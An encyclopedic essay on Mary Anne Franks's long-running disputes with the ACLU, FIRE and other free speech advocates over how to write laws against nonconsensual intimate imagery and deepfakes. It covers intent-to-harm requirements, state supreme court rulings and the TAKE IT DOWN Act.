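# Mary Anne Franks's disputes with civil libertarians over intimate image and deepfake laws

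## Franks, her opponents and the laws they argue about

In 2013, the American law professor Mary Anne Franks wrote the first model criminal law against sharing nude or sexual images of people without their consent. Such images are now called nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), though older sources, including some of Franks's own, use the terms "revenge porn" or "nonconsensual pornography". All fifty US states have laws against NCII. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers both NCII and sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated or altered images, now usually made with AI, that show a real person nude or in a sexual act.

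For more than a decade, Franks has argued with civil liberties organizations and free speech lawyers about how to write these laws. Hardly anyone denies that the images do harm, but the two sides disagree about how much a legislature may punish to prevent it, given that the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids government from abridging the freedom of speech.

### The model law and its critics

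The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI), the nonprofit that Franks leads, grew out of the case of Holly Jacobs, a doctoral student in Miami. Franks (2021) tells her story in *Drafting an Effective "Revenge Porn" Law*, a guide for legislators. Jacobs received an email threatening to release intimate photographs from a past relationship, and three days later the pictures were on more than 200 websites. She spent a month sending removal requests and got all the pictures taken down, but within two weeks they were back, on 300 sites. Police officers and lawyers told her that nobody had broken the law. She changed her name, started a campaign, and founded CCRI with the activist Charlotte Laws and two law professors, Franks and Danielle Citron.

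In a CCRI survey of 3,044 American adults on social media, which Franks cites in the guide, one in eight said that someone had shared their intimate images without consent or threatened to. One in twenty admitted to sharing such images of somebody else.

Franks drafted the model law while teaching at the University of Miami and moved to George Washington University in 2023. She has been CCRI's president since 2018. The 2021 version of her law makes it a crime to knowingly share, or threaten to share, an image that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person taking part in a sexual act, if the sharer knows that the person has not consented or recklessly disregards that risk. It exempts images of voluntary exposure in public or commercial settings, and disclosures in the public interest, such as reports to the police. It does not require that the sharer meant to hurt anyone,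 and that omission has caused much of her conflict with critics.

Her curriculum vitae, published by GW Law (2024), lists help to legislators in more than thirty states, briefs defending NCII laws in the courts of Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota, Texas and Indiana, and a model statute on deepfakes that became the template for an Illinois bill in 2023. According to her official GW Law biography, *Mary Anne Franks*, she was also the reporter, or lead drafter, for a 2018 model act on civil lawsuits over NCII from the Uniform Law Commission, which writes model legislation for the states. Franks notes that the final state laws often depart from what CCRI recommended.

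Franks's opponents include three civil liberties organizations. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has gone to court for constitutional rights since 1920 and works through state affiliates that sometimes disagree. It has pressed for a narrower definition of the crime and challenged Arizona's law in court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a San Francisco nonprofit, defends speech and privacy online. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) began in 1999 by defending speech on university campuses and expanded to free speech cases of every kind in 2022.

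### From three states to fifty

Before CCRI existed, only New Jersey, Alaska and Texas had criminal laws that applied directly to NCII, and in 2014 a Texas court struck down part of that state's statute. *"Revenge Porn" Reform* (Franks, 2017) reported that thirty-eight states and Washington, D.C., had such laws by July 2017. In October 2021 Franks put the count at forty-eight, including two still waiting for a governor's signature. South Carolina was the last state, and its governor signed the law on May 12, 2025 (South Carolina General Assembly, 2025). Ballotpedia's *Nonconsensual pornography (revenge porn) laws in the United States* lists laws in all fifty states and Washington, D.C., as of June 2025.

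Congress moved more slowly. Franks began work on a federal criminal bill with Representative Jackie Speier of California in 2013. Speier introduced the bill in 2016, two revised versions followed, and the House passed a version in 2021 as part of a larger bill on violence against women. The following year, Congress instead gave victims a right to sue in federal court.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a federal crime to publish NCII, whether the image is authentic or a "digital forgery", the Act's term for a deepfake. It also requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, according to the summary accompanying *Digital Forgeries, Real Felonies* (DiResta, Franks and colleagues, 2025). The Senate passed the Act unanimously on February 13, 2025 (Williams, 2025, *Free Speech Advocates Express Concerns As TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes*). The House followed in April by 409 votes to 2, according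 to the advocacy group Public Knowledge, and President Trump signed it in May.

Despite the lopsided votes for the bill, Franks's organization, CCRI, and her usual opponents both objected to it, at least on the removal duty. EFF called the bill well-intentioned but warned that it gives powerful people a tool for forcing lawful speech off the internet. It also pointed to existing state laws (48 by its count, which was out of date). More surprisingly, Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions* reported that CCRI could not support the bill either, after campaigning for a federal crime for more than ten years.

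### Four legal ideas

Most of the later arguments turn on a few terms from criminal and constitutional law.

Mental state, or *mens rea*, is what a defendant must have intended, known or disregarded about each element of a crime. Motive is the reason for acting. Suppose a man forwards a nude photograph of a former girlfriend to a group chat because he thinks his friends will enjoy it. His mental state includes sharing it on purpose and knowing she would object, while his motive is to entertain his friends. Under Franks's model law he is guilty. He may well go free under a law with an intent-to-harm requirement, which confines the crime to people who meant to harass, humiliate or otherwise hurt the person shown. In South Carolina, intent to harm affects the severity of the crime rather than whether there is one. A first offense is a felony carrying up to five years in prison if the sharer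 meant to cause harm, and a misdemeanor carrying up to one year if not, according to South Carolina Public Radio (2025).

Franks says that intent-to-harm requirements "confuse mens rea with motive", but the two can overlap. Burglary, for example, traditionally requires that the intruder enter in order to commit a further crime, and lawyers treat this purpose as part of the mens rea. Calling the wish to harm a motive therefore doesn't settle whether a legislature should require proof of it.

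Her model law sets a lower bar on the question of consent, which is recklessness. A person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustified risk that the person in the picture did not consent. The model law does not cover someone who is merely negligent, meaning that he failed to notice a risk he should have noticed.

Overbreadth is the objection that a law punishes a substantial amount of protected speech along with what it may lawfully punish. Franks has raised it herself. In 2013 she welcomed a Florida bill in principle but complained that it did not define nudity, so a mother who posted a bath picture of her baby on Facebook might be prosecuted. The best-known precedent in this area is *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated child pornography. Kauer explains in *Government AI regulation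 could censor protected speech online* that the justices thought the wording could reach material that only seemed to show children.

Courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. A ban on all nudity online would stop vengeful former partners, but it would also stop filmmakers, doctors and people who post pictures of themselves, so it would fail the test as too broad, however strong the interest. In *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Congress to pass the bill, arguing that the need to stop nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) was compelling and the bill was narrowly tailored. Critics of such laws tend to accept that the interest is compelling but argue that the laws are not narrowly tailored.

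In 2024 Franks counted five state supreme courts that had upheld laws against nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII). She also called the US Supreme Court's 2020 refusal to review the Illinois decision "pretty definitive". The consistent state rulings are stronger evidence for her position, because a refusal to hear a case sets no precedent.

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal statute, shields websites from most liability for what their users post. If a man uploads his ex-wife's intimate photograph to a forum, she can sue him and the state can prosecute him, but she ordinarily cannot sue the forum. Before the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the forum did not have to remove the picture unless it infringed a copyright or broke federal criminal law. Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions, so a federal offense can apply to websites that state laws generally cannot reach. Franks points out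 that it also does not protect a site that helps to create the unlawful content.

### Whose speech the First Amendment protects

Franks's drafting choices rest on a broader view of free speech law, which she set out in two books. According to Kosseff's (2019) summary in *The View from the Cult*, *The Cult of the Constitution* (2019) argues that for more than two centuries judges have read the Bill of Rights in ways that favor the privileged, and that near-absolute protection for online speech has amplified people who drive women and minorities out of public life. Free speech lawyers say a broad law has a "chilling effect" when it frightens people out of saying lawful things. Franks replies that abuse has a chilling effect too. If she is right, a legislature also affects who gets to speak when it does nothing. Her guide for legislators describes victims of NCII who withdraw from work, school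 and social media, and women who stay out of politics and journalism because they fear exposure.

In 2021 Franks went further and proposed rewriting the First and Second Amendments in a *Boston Globe* column. Jonathan Turley, later her colleague at George Washington University, called the column chilling and, in *Aggressively Individualistic* (Turley, 2021), took it as proof of an "anti-free speech movement" among academics.

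In *Fearless Speech* (2024), Franks distinguishes fearless speakers, who endanger themselves by criticizing someone more powerful, from reckless speakers, who endanger others. She holds that American law has mostly rewarded recklessness. In an October 2025 debate with Turley, summarized in The George Washington Law Review's *Volume 94 Symposium* (2025), she compared two Supreme Court cases. In *Whitney v. California* (1927), the justices upheld the conviction of a women's rights activist who had spoken against racism. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), they overruled *Whitney* and ruled in favor of a Ku Klux Klan leader. Another of her examples is Ida B. Wells, a Black journalist whom the First Amendment did not protect when a white mob destroyed her printing press after she wrote about lynching.

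Mchangama, a senior fellow at FIRE, makes the most damaging reply in his review, *"Fearless Speech" Doesn't Take First Amendment History Seriously*, where he accuses Franks of skipping the forty-two years between *Whitney* and *Brandenburg*. In those years the Court threw out the conviction of a Black man in Georgia for possessing Communist literature (1937), stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership lists of the NAACP, the civil rights organization (1958), and protected sit-in protesters in Louisiana (1961) and marchers in South Carolina (1963). Mchangama also says the book doesn't mention Frederick Douglass, who escaped slavery and called free speech "the dread of tyrants". The law professor Eugene Volokh published the review together with a response from Franks.

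Robert Corn-Revere, FIRE's chief counsel, made a similar point in person at an April 2025 event described in Brooklyn Law School's *"Fearless Speech" and First Amendment Spark Engaging Discussion at Trager Colloquium* (2025). He granted that the law had failed some fearless speakers, but said that once courts began to enforce the First Amendment in earnest, disenfranchised groups were the first to benefit. His example of a young Communist prosecuted for flying a red flag supports this, but his other example, *Near v. Minnesota*, is a poor fit because Near published an antisemitic scandal sheet. Even so, the history undercuts Franks's claim that the law has "consistently" favored the reckless. It also weakens the Wells example, because the mob attacked in 1892, decades before the Supreme Court applied the First Amendment to the states.

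FIRE's president, Greg Lukianoff, argues more generally that a majority can protect its own speech by voting, so only people with unpopular opinions need a constitutional right (quoted in Collins, 2024, *Let the uninhibited debate begin!*). Corn-Revere (2025), in *Fearless Speech Ignores History to Make a Point*, objects that "fearless" and "reckless" give a judge no coherent rule for deciding what to protect. That seems right if Franks means the words as a legal test, but she may not. The publisher's description of the book distinguishes the speech a democracy should protect from the speech it should promote, and Franks told the Brooklyn audience that she does not advocate simply banning speech that people dislike.

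Kosseff, who teaches cybersecurity law at the US Naval Academy and has written a qualified defense of Section 230, concedes the most to Franks. As a young reporter he relied on the First Amendment when the target of an investigation threatened him with legal action, and he still wants strong protection for speech. But he says Franks made him reconsider his views more than any other living scholar has, and he recommends weighing harms case by case, as courts do with anonymous posters. Before ordering a website to unmask a poster, a judge balances the strength of the victim's claim against the poster's right to speak.

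Franks and FIRE's staff seem never to have directly debated a bill on nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), but their positions on legislation differ. Franks drafts new offenses and testifies for them. In an essay on FIRE's website, Kauer, a former intern, attacks the TAKE IT DOWN Act as vague and argues that existing laws are often adequate. The essay is not an official FIRE statement. Kauer objects in particular that words like "humiliating" and "degrading" are subjective. In her guide, Franks had already made much the same complaint about "harass" and "embarrass."

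The closest thing to a direct exchange was between Franks and Nadine Strossen, a former president of the ACLU and now a senior fellow at FIRE, on FIRE's podcast So to Speak on June 20, 2024. They differed on general principle. Franks said that a mature legal system would admit that some harmful viewpoints deserve regulation, even at the risk of regulating too much, and that defamation and fraud law already accepts that risk. Strossen answered that government may never restrict speech solely for its viewpoint and must show that the speech, in context, directly causes or imminently threatens a specific and serious harm.

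Franks and Strossen held similar views on intimate images. Strossen called the intrusion on privacy profound and, according to FIRE's *So to Speak Podcast Transcript*, agreed with the court that had upheld Minnesota's law, which the state's ACLU affiliate had opposed. She left open whether prosecutors should have to prove a specific intent. Franks then used Strossen's own principle to criticize the ACLU, arguing that a law that punishes only vengeful sharers singles out a viewpoint, when what matters is the violation of privacy. Strossen replied that she did not know what positions the various ACLU affiliates had taken.

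## Must the prosecution prove an intent to harm?

The ACLU had taken a position years earlier on the question Strossen left open. During its lawsuit over Arizona's 2014 law, it sent the state's legislators a seven-part definition of the crime that included an intent to harm the person shown. Franks reproduced and attacked this definition in a 2015 HuffPost article, *The ACLU's Frat House Take on 'Revenge Porn'*.

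### Two definitions of the crime

| Element | ACLU definition | CCRI model law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can commit it | A current or former intimate partner of the person shown | Anyone |
| Source of the image | The sharer got it during, and because of, the relationship | Any source |
| What it shows | A recognizable person in a state of nudity | An identifiable person's exposed intimate parts, or that person taking part in a sexual act |
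| Privacy | The person shown reasonably expected privacy and understood that the image would stay private | Optional clause: the sharer knew or should have known that the person reasonably expected privacy |
| Act | Displaying the image | Knowingly disclosing it, or threatening to |
| Consent | Absent; no mental state specified | Absent; the sharer knows this or recklessly disregards the risk |
| Purpose | To harass, humiliate, embarrass or otherwise harm the person | No requirement |
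| Public interest | No crime if the display has a public or newsworthy purpose | Exceptions for disclosures in the public interest and for voluntary exposure in public or commercial settings |

Most of the argument has been about purpose, but the requirements in the first two rows also exclude many people. Under the ACLU's definition, a hacker, a roommate or a stranger who finds a lost phone cannot commit the crime, however malicious he is. The ACLU's wording on consent is looser than Franks's because it doesn't say what the sharer must know. Franks requires the disclosure itself to be purposeful or knowing, so a person who sends a photograph by accident commits no crime.

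### Franks's case against the requirement

Franks's objection that a wish to harm is a motive, not a mental state, cannot decide the matter alone, as the burglary example showed, but it did persuade one court. In *People v. Austin* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court reviewed a law based on CCRI's model, which a trial judge had faulted for not requiring "malicious intent". The justices answered that the law already specified mental states, since the sharer had to act on purpose and had to know, or have reason to know, that the person had not consented. They saw no need to add malice, because the victim loses the same privacy whatever the sharer wanted. A few paragraphs later, though, they held that a wrongful motive is inherent in sharing such an image without consent. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their reasoning, because if every such disclosure involves a bad motive, prosecutors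 could easily prove one and there would be no need to dispute the requirement.

Franks also compares intimate images with medical records, financial data and phone records. She says criminal laws forbid people to disclose those without authorization, and none requires an intent to harass. Scott Greenfield, a criminal defense lawyer who writes the blog Simple Justice, replied that such laws govern information held by regulated businesses. He has a point, because a hospital clerk, unlike a boyfriend, takes on a duty of confidentiality with the job. But that difference bears on whether the state may punish the boyfriend at all. It doesn't explain why his malice should matter if the state may punish him. The Illinois Supreme Court accepted the comparison and warned that striking down the NCII law would cast doubt on the state's protections for medical records, biometric data and Social Security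 numbers.

Her constitutional argument is weaker. Franks argues that punishing only vengeful sharers singles out a viewpoint, an objection she later put to Strossen. She cites *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on symbols, such as burning crosses, that provoke anger over race, religion or gender. But *R.A.V.* concerned the topic of a message more than the speaker's intentions toward a particular person. She also cites rulings against cyberbullying laws in New York and North Carolina, but by her own account those courts objected that words like "harass" and "torment" were vague, which better wording might fix. Intent clauses were also the norm. In *But, I Didn't Mean to Hurt You*, Foley (2021) counted them in 36 of 50 laws, which covered forty-eight states, Washington, D.C., and Guam. Like Franks, Foley wants the clauses removed, but concedes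 that laws without them are more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges.

Every state already has harassment laws, and Franks says that an NCII law with an intent clause merely repeats them. Lee Rowland, then a staff attorney at the ACLU, also pointed to existing laws in a 2015 essay on the ACLU of Northern California's website, but she concluded that the authorities should enforce those against stalking, threats and extortion, and that legislators should think hard before adding a new felony. Both overstate the overlap. Harassment statutes often require repeated conduct or contact with the victim, so a vengeful man who uploads one video to a pornography site may not violate them but still be guilty under an NCII law with an intent clause. Franks's objection to intent clauses is stronger for people who share images for fun or profit, whom neither kind of law covers.

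Franks tells legislators that nearly 80% of perpetrators report a motive other than hurting the victim. The figure comes from the CCRI survey, reported in *2017 Nationwide Online Study of Nonconsensual Porn Victimization and Perpetration* (Eaton, Jacobs and Ruvalcaba, 2017). One in twenty respondents, 159 people, admitted to sharing an image, and the researchers asked them why, allowing more than one answer. Of these, 126 people (79%) chose the option that they were just sharing with friends and "didn't intend to hurt the person". Twelve percent, about 19 people, said they were upset with the person or wanted to do harm.

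The 80% figure represents 126 of 159 sharers. CCRI recruited its respondents with Facebook advertisements, so they were not a random sample, and Eaton and colleagues warn against generalizing beyond them. This matters more than the small number of sharers, since a random sample of 159 would have a margin of error of only about six percentage points. People who admit to something shameful also have good reason to say they meant no harm. And the survey counts sharers rather than measuring the damage they did, so a man who put his former girlfriend's pictures on 300 websites would count the same as a man who texted one picture to a friend.

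But Franks's argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. If only half as many sharers lacked malice, an intent clause would still excuse a large share of them. Her guide also gives examples that don't rely on the survey: California Highway Patrol officers who, as a "game", passed around intimate pictures of women they had arrested, nursing home workers who posted naked patients on Snapchat, and the people who distributed celebrities' stolen photographs in 2014.

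Katelyn Bowden, who co-founded the victims' group BADASS Army, told the news site MuckRock that intent clauses make the laws nearly unenforceable. In her own case, a man stole her former partner's phone and posted her pictures from it, with no clear wish to hurt her, and the police said they could do nothing. But Ohio, where she lived, had no NCII law then, according to MuckRock's *Revenge porn laws face an unexpected civil rights obstacle*. Her case therefore doesn't show that intent clauses make such laws hard to enforce.

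### The "frat house" article and the replies

The title of Franks's article refers to a scandal at Penn State. Members of the Kappa Delta Rho fraternity were accused of photographing naked, unconscious women and posting the pictures to Facebook groups, one of which had 144 members. A fraternity member told Philadelphia magazine that it was satire and that nobody meant to hurt anyone. Franks found "a very similar attitude" at the ACLU. She ended the article by writing that the fraternity brothers "don't see women as people" and asking, "What's the ACLU's answer?"

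Rowland's essay, which appeared after Arizona agreed to stop enforcing its law, was much milder. It mentioned "victim advocates" but not Franks. Rowland granted their main point, calling it "undoubtedly true" that a woman's humiliation grows each time someone shares the image, whatever the motive. She still thought that any law likely to survive in court should have an intent element, because "the Constitution means making tough calls sometimes". Her concession refutes Franks's charge that the ACLU regards such exposure as trivial. But she did not rebut Franks's legal argument, because she named no precedent that requires proof of malice.

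Greenfield thought Rowland was far too polite. In an open letter to her on his blog in July 2015, he called Franks "the Grand Inquisitor", accused her of lying and urged the ACLU to stop trying to compromise with her. The letter makes few legal arguments apart from the point about regulated businesses. Greenfield did say that even Citron, Franks's colleague at CCRI, accepted the need for "a mens rea requirement of intent". That phrase does not distinguish between an intent to share, which Franks's model law in effect requires, and an intent to harm.

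Franks angered him partly by writing that ACLU representatives had at first suggested that the First Amendment ruled out any criminal law against NCII, and that the organization later retreated to its narrow definition. She named no representative and quoted no statement, and Greenfield offered no evidence against her. The Arizona letter shows only that the ACLU came to accept a narrow crime. Rowland still showed some reluctance in an essay that praised Google's and Reddit's acceptance of removal requests as a victory "achieved without a new criminal law". That is consistent with Franks's account but doesn't prove it.

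### Rhode Island

If legislators feel compelled to mention harm, Franks suggests falling back on an objective test of whether a reasonable person would know that the disclosure would cause harm or distress. Rhode Island adopted a similar test, but the ACLU's affiliate there still fought it.

Rhode Island Governor Gina Raimondo vetoed an NCII bill in 2016 on constitutional grounds. The state's attorney general tried again in 2018 with a revised bill. It applied to a sharer who knew that the person shown would suffer harm or who recklessly disregarded that risk. Harm included emotional distress, financial loss and damage to reputation. The penalty was up to a year in prison. In *Legal Memo in Support of Request for veto of 18-H 7452* (2018), the ACLU of Rhode Island and three media and free speech groups asked Raimondo to veto this bill too, but she signed it in June.

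The memo makes a better case for an intent element than Rowland did. News organizations often publish pictures they know will hurt someone, and the hurtful content may be what makes a picture news. The bill exempted matters of public concern, but an editor could not be sure a jury would agree with him about what qualified. The memo's example is Anthony Weiner, the former congressman who sent pictures of himself to women he met online. A jury might decide that his conduct was a matter of public concern but the picture was not. An editor who only had to show that he bore Weiner no malice would be safer, though not entirely safe, because someone who exposes a politician may well want to embarrass him, and the ACLU's definition lists an intent to embarrass. That may be why the definition also has a newsworthiness exception.

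The ACLU of Rhode Island says on its web page about the bill, *"Revenge Porn" (H 7452A, S 2581A)*, that the law applies "regardless of the sender's intent". The page omits the requirement that the sender know of the harm or disregard the risk of it, which the memo had described correctly. In 2019, the Illinois Supreme Court instead listed Rhode Island among the states that require malice. Laws like this one make any count of states with an intent requirement uncertain. The memo listed eleven state laws without such a requirement in 2018, five of which required serious harm instead. The Illinois court found only four a year later, when more states had laws.

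### Five state high courts

In *State v. VanBuren* (2018), Vermont's supreme court applied strict scrutiny and upheld the state's intimate image law as narrowly tailored to protect privacy. But the law requires an "intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten, or coerce" the person shown, so the ruling does not settle whether a law without that requirement would be constitutional.

Illinois's law had no intent-to-harm clause, and Bethany Austin was a sympathetic defendant. She shared an online account with her fiancé, and nude photographs that a neighbor had sent him appeared on her iPad. After the couple split up, he told family and friends that Austin was crazy and no longer cooked or did chores. She responded with a letter giving her side, enclosing his text messages with the neighbor and four of the photographs. Prosecutors charged her with a felony. She could not have committed the crime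 under the ACLU's definition, because she had never been the neighbor's partner. An ordinary intent-to-harm clause would have required a jury to decide whether she wanted to clear her name, humiliate the neighbor, or both.

The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the law 5–2. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny and requires that a law serve a substantial interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The majority reasoned that the law regulates how someone obtains and spreads an image rather than what the image shows, and that it concerns purely private matters. Both parties had assumed that strict scrutiny applied, and so did Justice Rita Garman in dissent. She pointed out that sharing a private picture of a clothed person is no crime under the law, so the content must matter. That seems right, and it weakens *Austin* as a precedent.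 She would have struck the law down, partly because it requires neither a malicious purpose nor proof of harm, which "casts the net of criminality too far", as the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin quoted her in *Illinois revenge porn law survives high court challenge* (2019). In their petition in *Austin v. Illinois*, Austin's lawyers asked the US Supreme Court to hold that such laws need a specific intent to cause harm, but the Court declined to hear the case in 2020.

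Franks gained a stronger precedent in Minnesota. According to the Star Tribune, Michael Casillas sent a video of his former girlfriend having sex with another man to 44 people and posted it online. He received a sentence of nearly two years, but an appeals court reversed his conviction. In a brief that the Media Coalition describes in *Minnesota v. Casillas*, booksellers, publishers and press photographers argued that the law failed strict scrutiny because it did not require proof of intent to harm. The ACLU of Minnesota also argued that the law was not narrowly tailored. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI) replied that harm to privacy does not depend on anyone's motive. In *State v Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court unanimously sided with CCRI and held that the law survives strict scrutiny, according to Justia's summary of *State v. Casillas*.

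The justices declined to examine overbreadth separately because they had "great difficulty imagining" a law that could pass strict scrutiny and still be overbroad. Simple Justice's *Minnesota Upholds Revenge Porn Statute, Overbreadth Be Damned* (2021) objected that a law might be as narrow as its purpose allows and still punish too much protected speech. That is possible in theory, but neither Casillas nor his supporters had found an example.

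Indiana's supreme court reached the same result in *State v. Katz* (2022), also applying strict scrutiny to a law without an intent-to-harm element. A mid-level Texas court struck down that state's law in 2018. The law required that the disclosure cause harm, but not that the sharer intend it, and the judges suggested that a malice element might have narrowed it enough to be constitutional. The state's highest criminal court reversed that decision in 2021 after reading the statute narrowly.

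Four of the five courts upheld laws that did not require proof of malice, and Rowland's prediction has not come true. The laws in Illinois and Minnesota also went further than Franks's model by allowing a conviction if the sharer should have known that the person did not consent, whereas her model requires recklessness.

### The federal offense, and the fraternity case

Congress took a middle course in the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). When the image shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it and either intended or caused harm. The Congressional Research Service reads the text the same way. Harm includes psychological, financial and reputational harm. If the image is authentic, the defendant must also have known, or reasonably should have known, that the person expected privacy. If it is a deepfake, the person must not have consented to its publication,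 but the Act does not specify what the defendant had to know about consent. When the image shows a minor, prosecutors must prove that the defendant's purpose was to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. The Act leaves child pornography to other statutes.

Suppose a fraternity member posts photographs of naked, unconscious women, with their faces visible, to a members-only Facebook group because he finds them funny. Under the ACLU's definition he is not guilty, because he was never the women's partner, he didn't get the pictures through a relationship, and he wanted to amuse his friends. Pennsylvania's law at the time of the Penn State scandal would not have covered him either, because it applied only to people who meant to "harass, annoy or alarm" a current or former partner. If he took the photographs himself, he may have broken one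 of the many state laws against recording people's intimate parts without permission, but a friend who only reposted them would not have.

He is guilty under the CCRI model law, even if he meant it as a joke. He shared the pictures knowingly, the women are identifiable, and he knew that they were unconscious and had not agreed to anything.

He is probably also guilty of the federal offense and could go to prison for up to two years. He might argue that posting to a closed group is not publishing, a word the criminal part of the Act does not define. The prosecution would also have to prove harm, because he intended none. That should be easy if a woman finds out and suffers. If she never learns about the photographs, prosecutors would need to find some other injury, such as damage to her reputation among the men in the group. Under Franks's model, they would not have to prove any injury.

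## Which images the laws cover, from news photographs to deepfakes

A law that ignores the sharer's motive must exclude harmless pictures some other way, such as through a tight definition or a list of exceptions. Arizona's 2014 law did neither well. The law made it a felony to intentionally disclose, display or publish an image of another person nude or engaged in sexual activity if the sharer knew, or should have known, that the person had not consented. The maximum sentence was three years and nine months in prison.

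### Arizona's nude photo law

The ACLU challenged the law in federal court in September 2014. According to the ACLU's *First Amendment Lawsuit Challenges Arizona Criminal Law Banning Nude Images* (2014), its clients were five Arizona booksellers, the publisher of the Phoenix New Times, and groups representing publishers, booksellers, librarians and press photographers. Gayle Shanks, who owned one of the bookstores, asked how she was supposed to know whether the people pictured in her books had given permission.

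The ACLU's summary of *Antigone Books v. Horne* lists people who could go to prison under the law: a professor who shows a class "Napalm Girl", the Pulitzer Prize-winning photograph of a naked Vietnamese girl fleeing a napalm attack; a newsstand owner who sells a magazine with pictures of naked prisoners abused at Abu Ghraib; a teacher who shows pregnant women pictures of breastfeeding; and a mother who shows her sister a nude picture of her baby. The list also includes libraries that offer internet access, a weak example because the law punished only intentional disclosures and a library doesn't choose what its patrons look up. The other examples fit the wording of the law well.

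The ACLU objected that the law didn't require malice, but it also had objections Franks could share. The law applied even if nobody could recognize the person in the picture, and even if that person had never expected privacy and had suffered no harm.

In July 2015 a federal judge permanently barred Arizona's prosecutors from enforcing the law, as the ACLU's *Judge Halts Enforcement of Unconstitutional Nude Photo Law in Arizona* (2015) reported. The state had agreed to the order in a settlement, so the case set no precedent on how narrow such a law must be.

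Franks had recommended a public interest exception before the ACLU sued Arizona. Citron and Franks (2014), in *Criminalizing Revenge Porn*, advised legislators to punish disclosure "if and only if" the image does not concern a matter of public importance. They also thought a law requiring proof of harm might better withstand an overbreadth challenge. The people they thanked for comments included Lee Rowland, the ACLU lawyer who brought that suit a few months later.

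Her first draft, from 2013, had no such exception. It exempted law enforcement, legal proceedings, reports of unlawful activity, and voluntary exposure in public or commercial settings. But it applied only if the person shown had a reasonable expectation of privacy, so it probably would not have covered a photograph taken on an open road in wartime.

### The model law's exceptions

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative's *Model State Law* now exempts disclosures in the public interest, "including but not limited to" reports of unlawful conduct and the ordinary work of police, courts and doctors. It still exempts images of voluntary exposure, which protects people who forward commercial pornography or report a flasher. The clause on expectation of privacy is now optional, partly because it is a poor fit for cases in which someone films a sexual assault in a public place.

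These changes leave the professor with less protection than the 2013 draft gave him. The girl in "Napalm Girl" did not expose herself voluntarily, so he has to rely on the public interest exception, which doesn't mention news, history or education. A court seems very unlikely to rule against him, but a bookseller with less famous pictures would have to trust a prosecutor's judgment. Franks tells legislators to keep the exception narrow. Her example of its use is a parent who sends a platform links to a victim's pictures to get them removed. A Maryland bill that Citron and Franks described in 2014 was clearer, because it exempted anyone acting for a genuine "scientific, educational, governmental, news, or other similar public purpose".

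Franks's model law protects the mother with the baby picture less clearly than Franks suggests. To protect such parents, Franks advises in her guide against including drawings, buttocks, or nipples visible through wet fabric. But her definition of intimate parts includes "naked genitals" at any age, and only the female nipple has to be "post-pubescent". The model law therefore covers a bath picture unless a parent can consent on the baby's behalf. Courts would presumably accept a parent's consent, but the model law has no provision for it.

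Pictures of politicians test the exception in the other direction. Citron and Franks wrote about Anthony Weiner's pictures before the ACLU of Rhode Island used him as its example. They suggested that voters might have a legitimate interest in knowing about the pictures but not in seeing them. Five pages later they wrote that a law with a proper exception would not apply to Sydney Leathers, the woman who released some of the pictures during his 2013 campaign for mayor of New York. These positions conflict if the exception depends on the picture itself.

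Franks took a firmer position on Katie Hill, a California congresswoman who resigned in 2019 after nude photographs of her appeared in the media. Franks argued in the Washington Post that the pictures had nothing to do with Hill's conduct. Hill sued the Daily Mail under California's law on intimate images. In 2021 a Los Angeles judge, required to consider the public interest at the outset of such a case, found that it was present and sided with the newspaper. A public interest exception can therefore protect publishers whom Franks would not excuse.

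### A rule about content or a rule about privacy

Mark Bennett, a criminal defense lawyer in Houston, thought no exception could save Franks's law. In a post on his firm's website, Bennett & Bennett (2013), he argued that it restricts speech based on its content, since it punishes sharing a picture of a person having sex but not one of the same person writing a blog. Such laws are presumptively invalid unless the speech belongs to a category that the First Amendment has never protected, such as obscenity, defamation, fraud or incitement.

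Bennett relied on *United States v. Stevens* (2010), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on depictions of animal cruelty. The justices called the government's proposal to weigh the value of such speech against its harm to society "startling and dangerous". Bennett reasoned that a Court unwilling to make an exception for videos of people torturing animals would not make one for nude photographs.

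He also rejected the attempt to call the images obscene. Obscenity is a property of a work, he pointed out, so a picture that was not obscene when a woman sent it to her boyfriend does not become obscene when the boyfriend forwards it. This seems right, and Citron and Franks had softened the claim by 2014. Franks had written that such disclosures "easily" qualify as patently offensive, but she and Citron now wrote that the disclosures "could".

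In a bitter exchange, Bennett accused Citron of trying to mislead her readers and Franks of "stamping her foot". He also complained that Franks had put some of her critics in a "threatened sexist" category. But he agreed with her that the images harm women, and he conceded that the Supreme Court might someday recognize a new category of unprotected speech.

Citron and Franks answered that these laws protect privacy, as laws on wiretapping and medical records do. Their main precedent was *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). Someone had illegally recorded a phone call between two teachers' union officials, and a radio host who had no part in the recording played it on air. The Supreme Court protected him because the call concerned a public dispute over teachers' pay. But it left open whether the state could punish the disclosure of "domestic gossip or other information of purely private concern".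 Lower courts had gone further in civil cases. In one, over a sex tape of the actress Pamela Anderson and the musician Bret Michaels, the judge found that the public had no legitimate interest in the recording.

Bennett had objected in advance that these were civil cases and that a prison sentence is different. Citron and Franks replied that the Supreme Court generally applies the same First Amendment rules to both. They quoted *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which held that a state may not use civil law to do what the Constitution forbids it to do with a criminal statute. The quotation helps them less than they suggest, because it shows that speech immune from prosecution is also immune from lawsuits, and they needed the reverse, that speech open to lawsuits is also open to prosecution.

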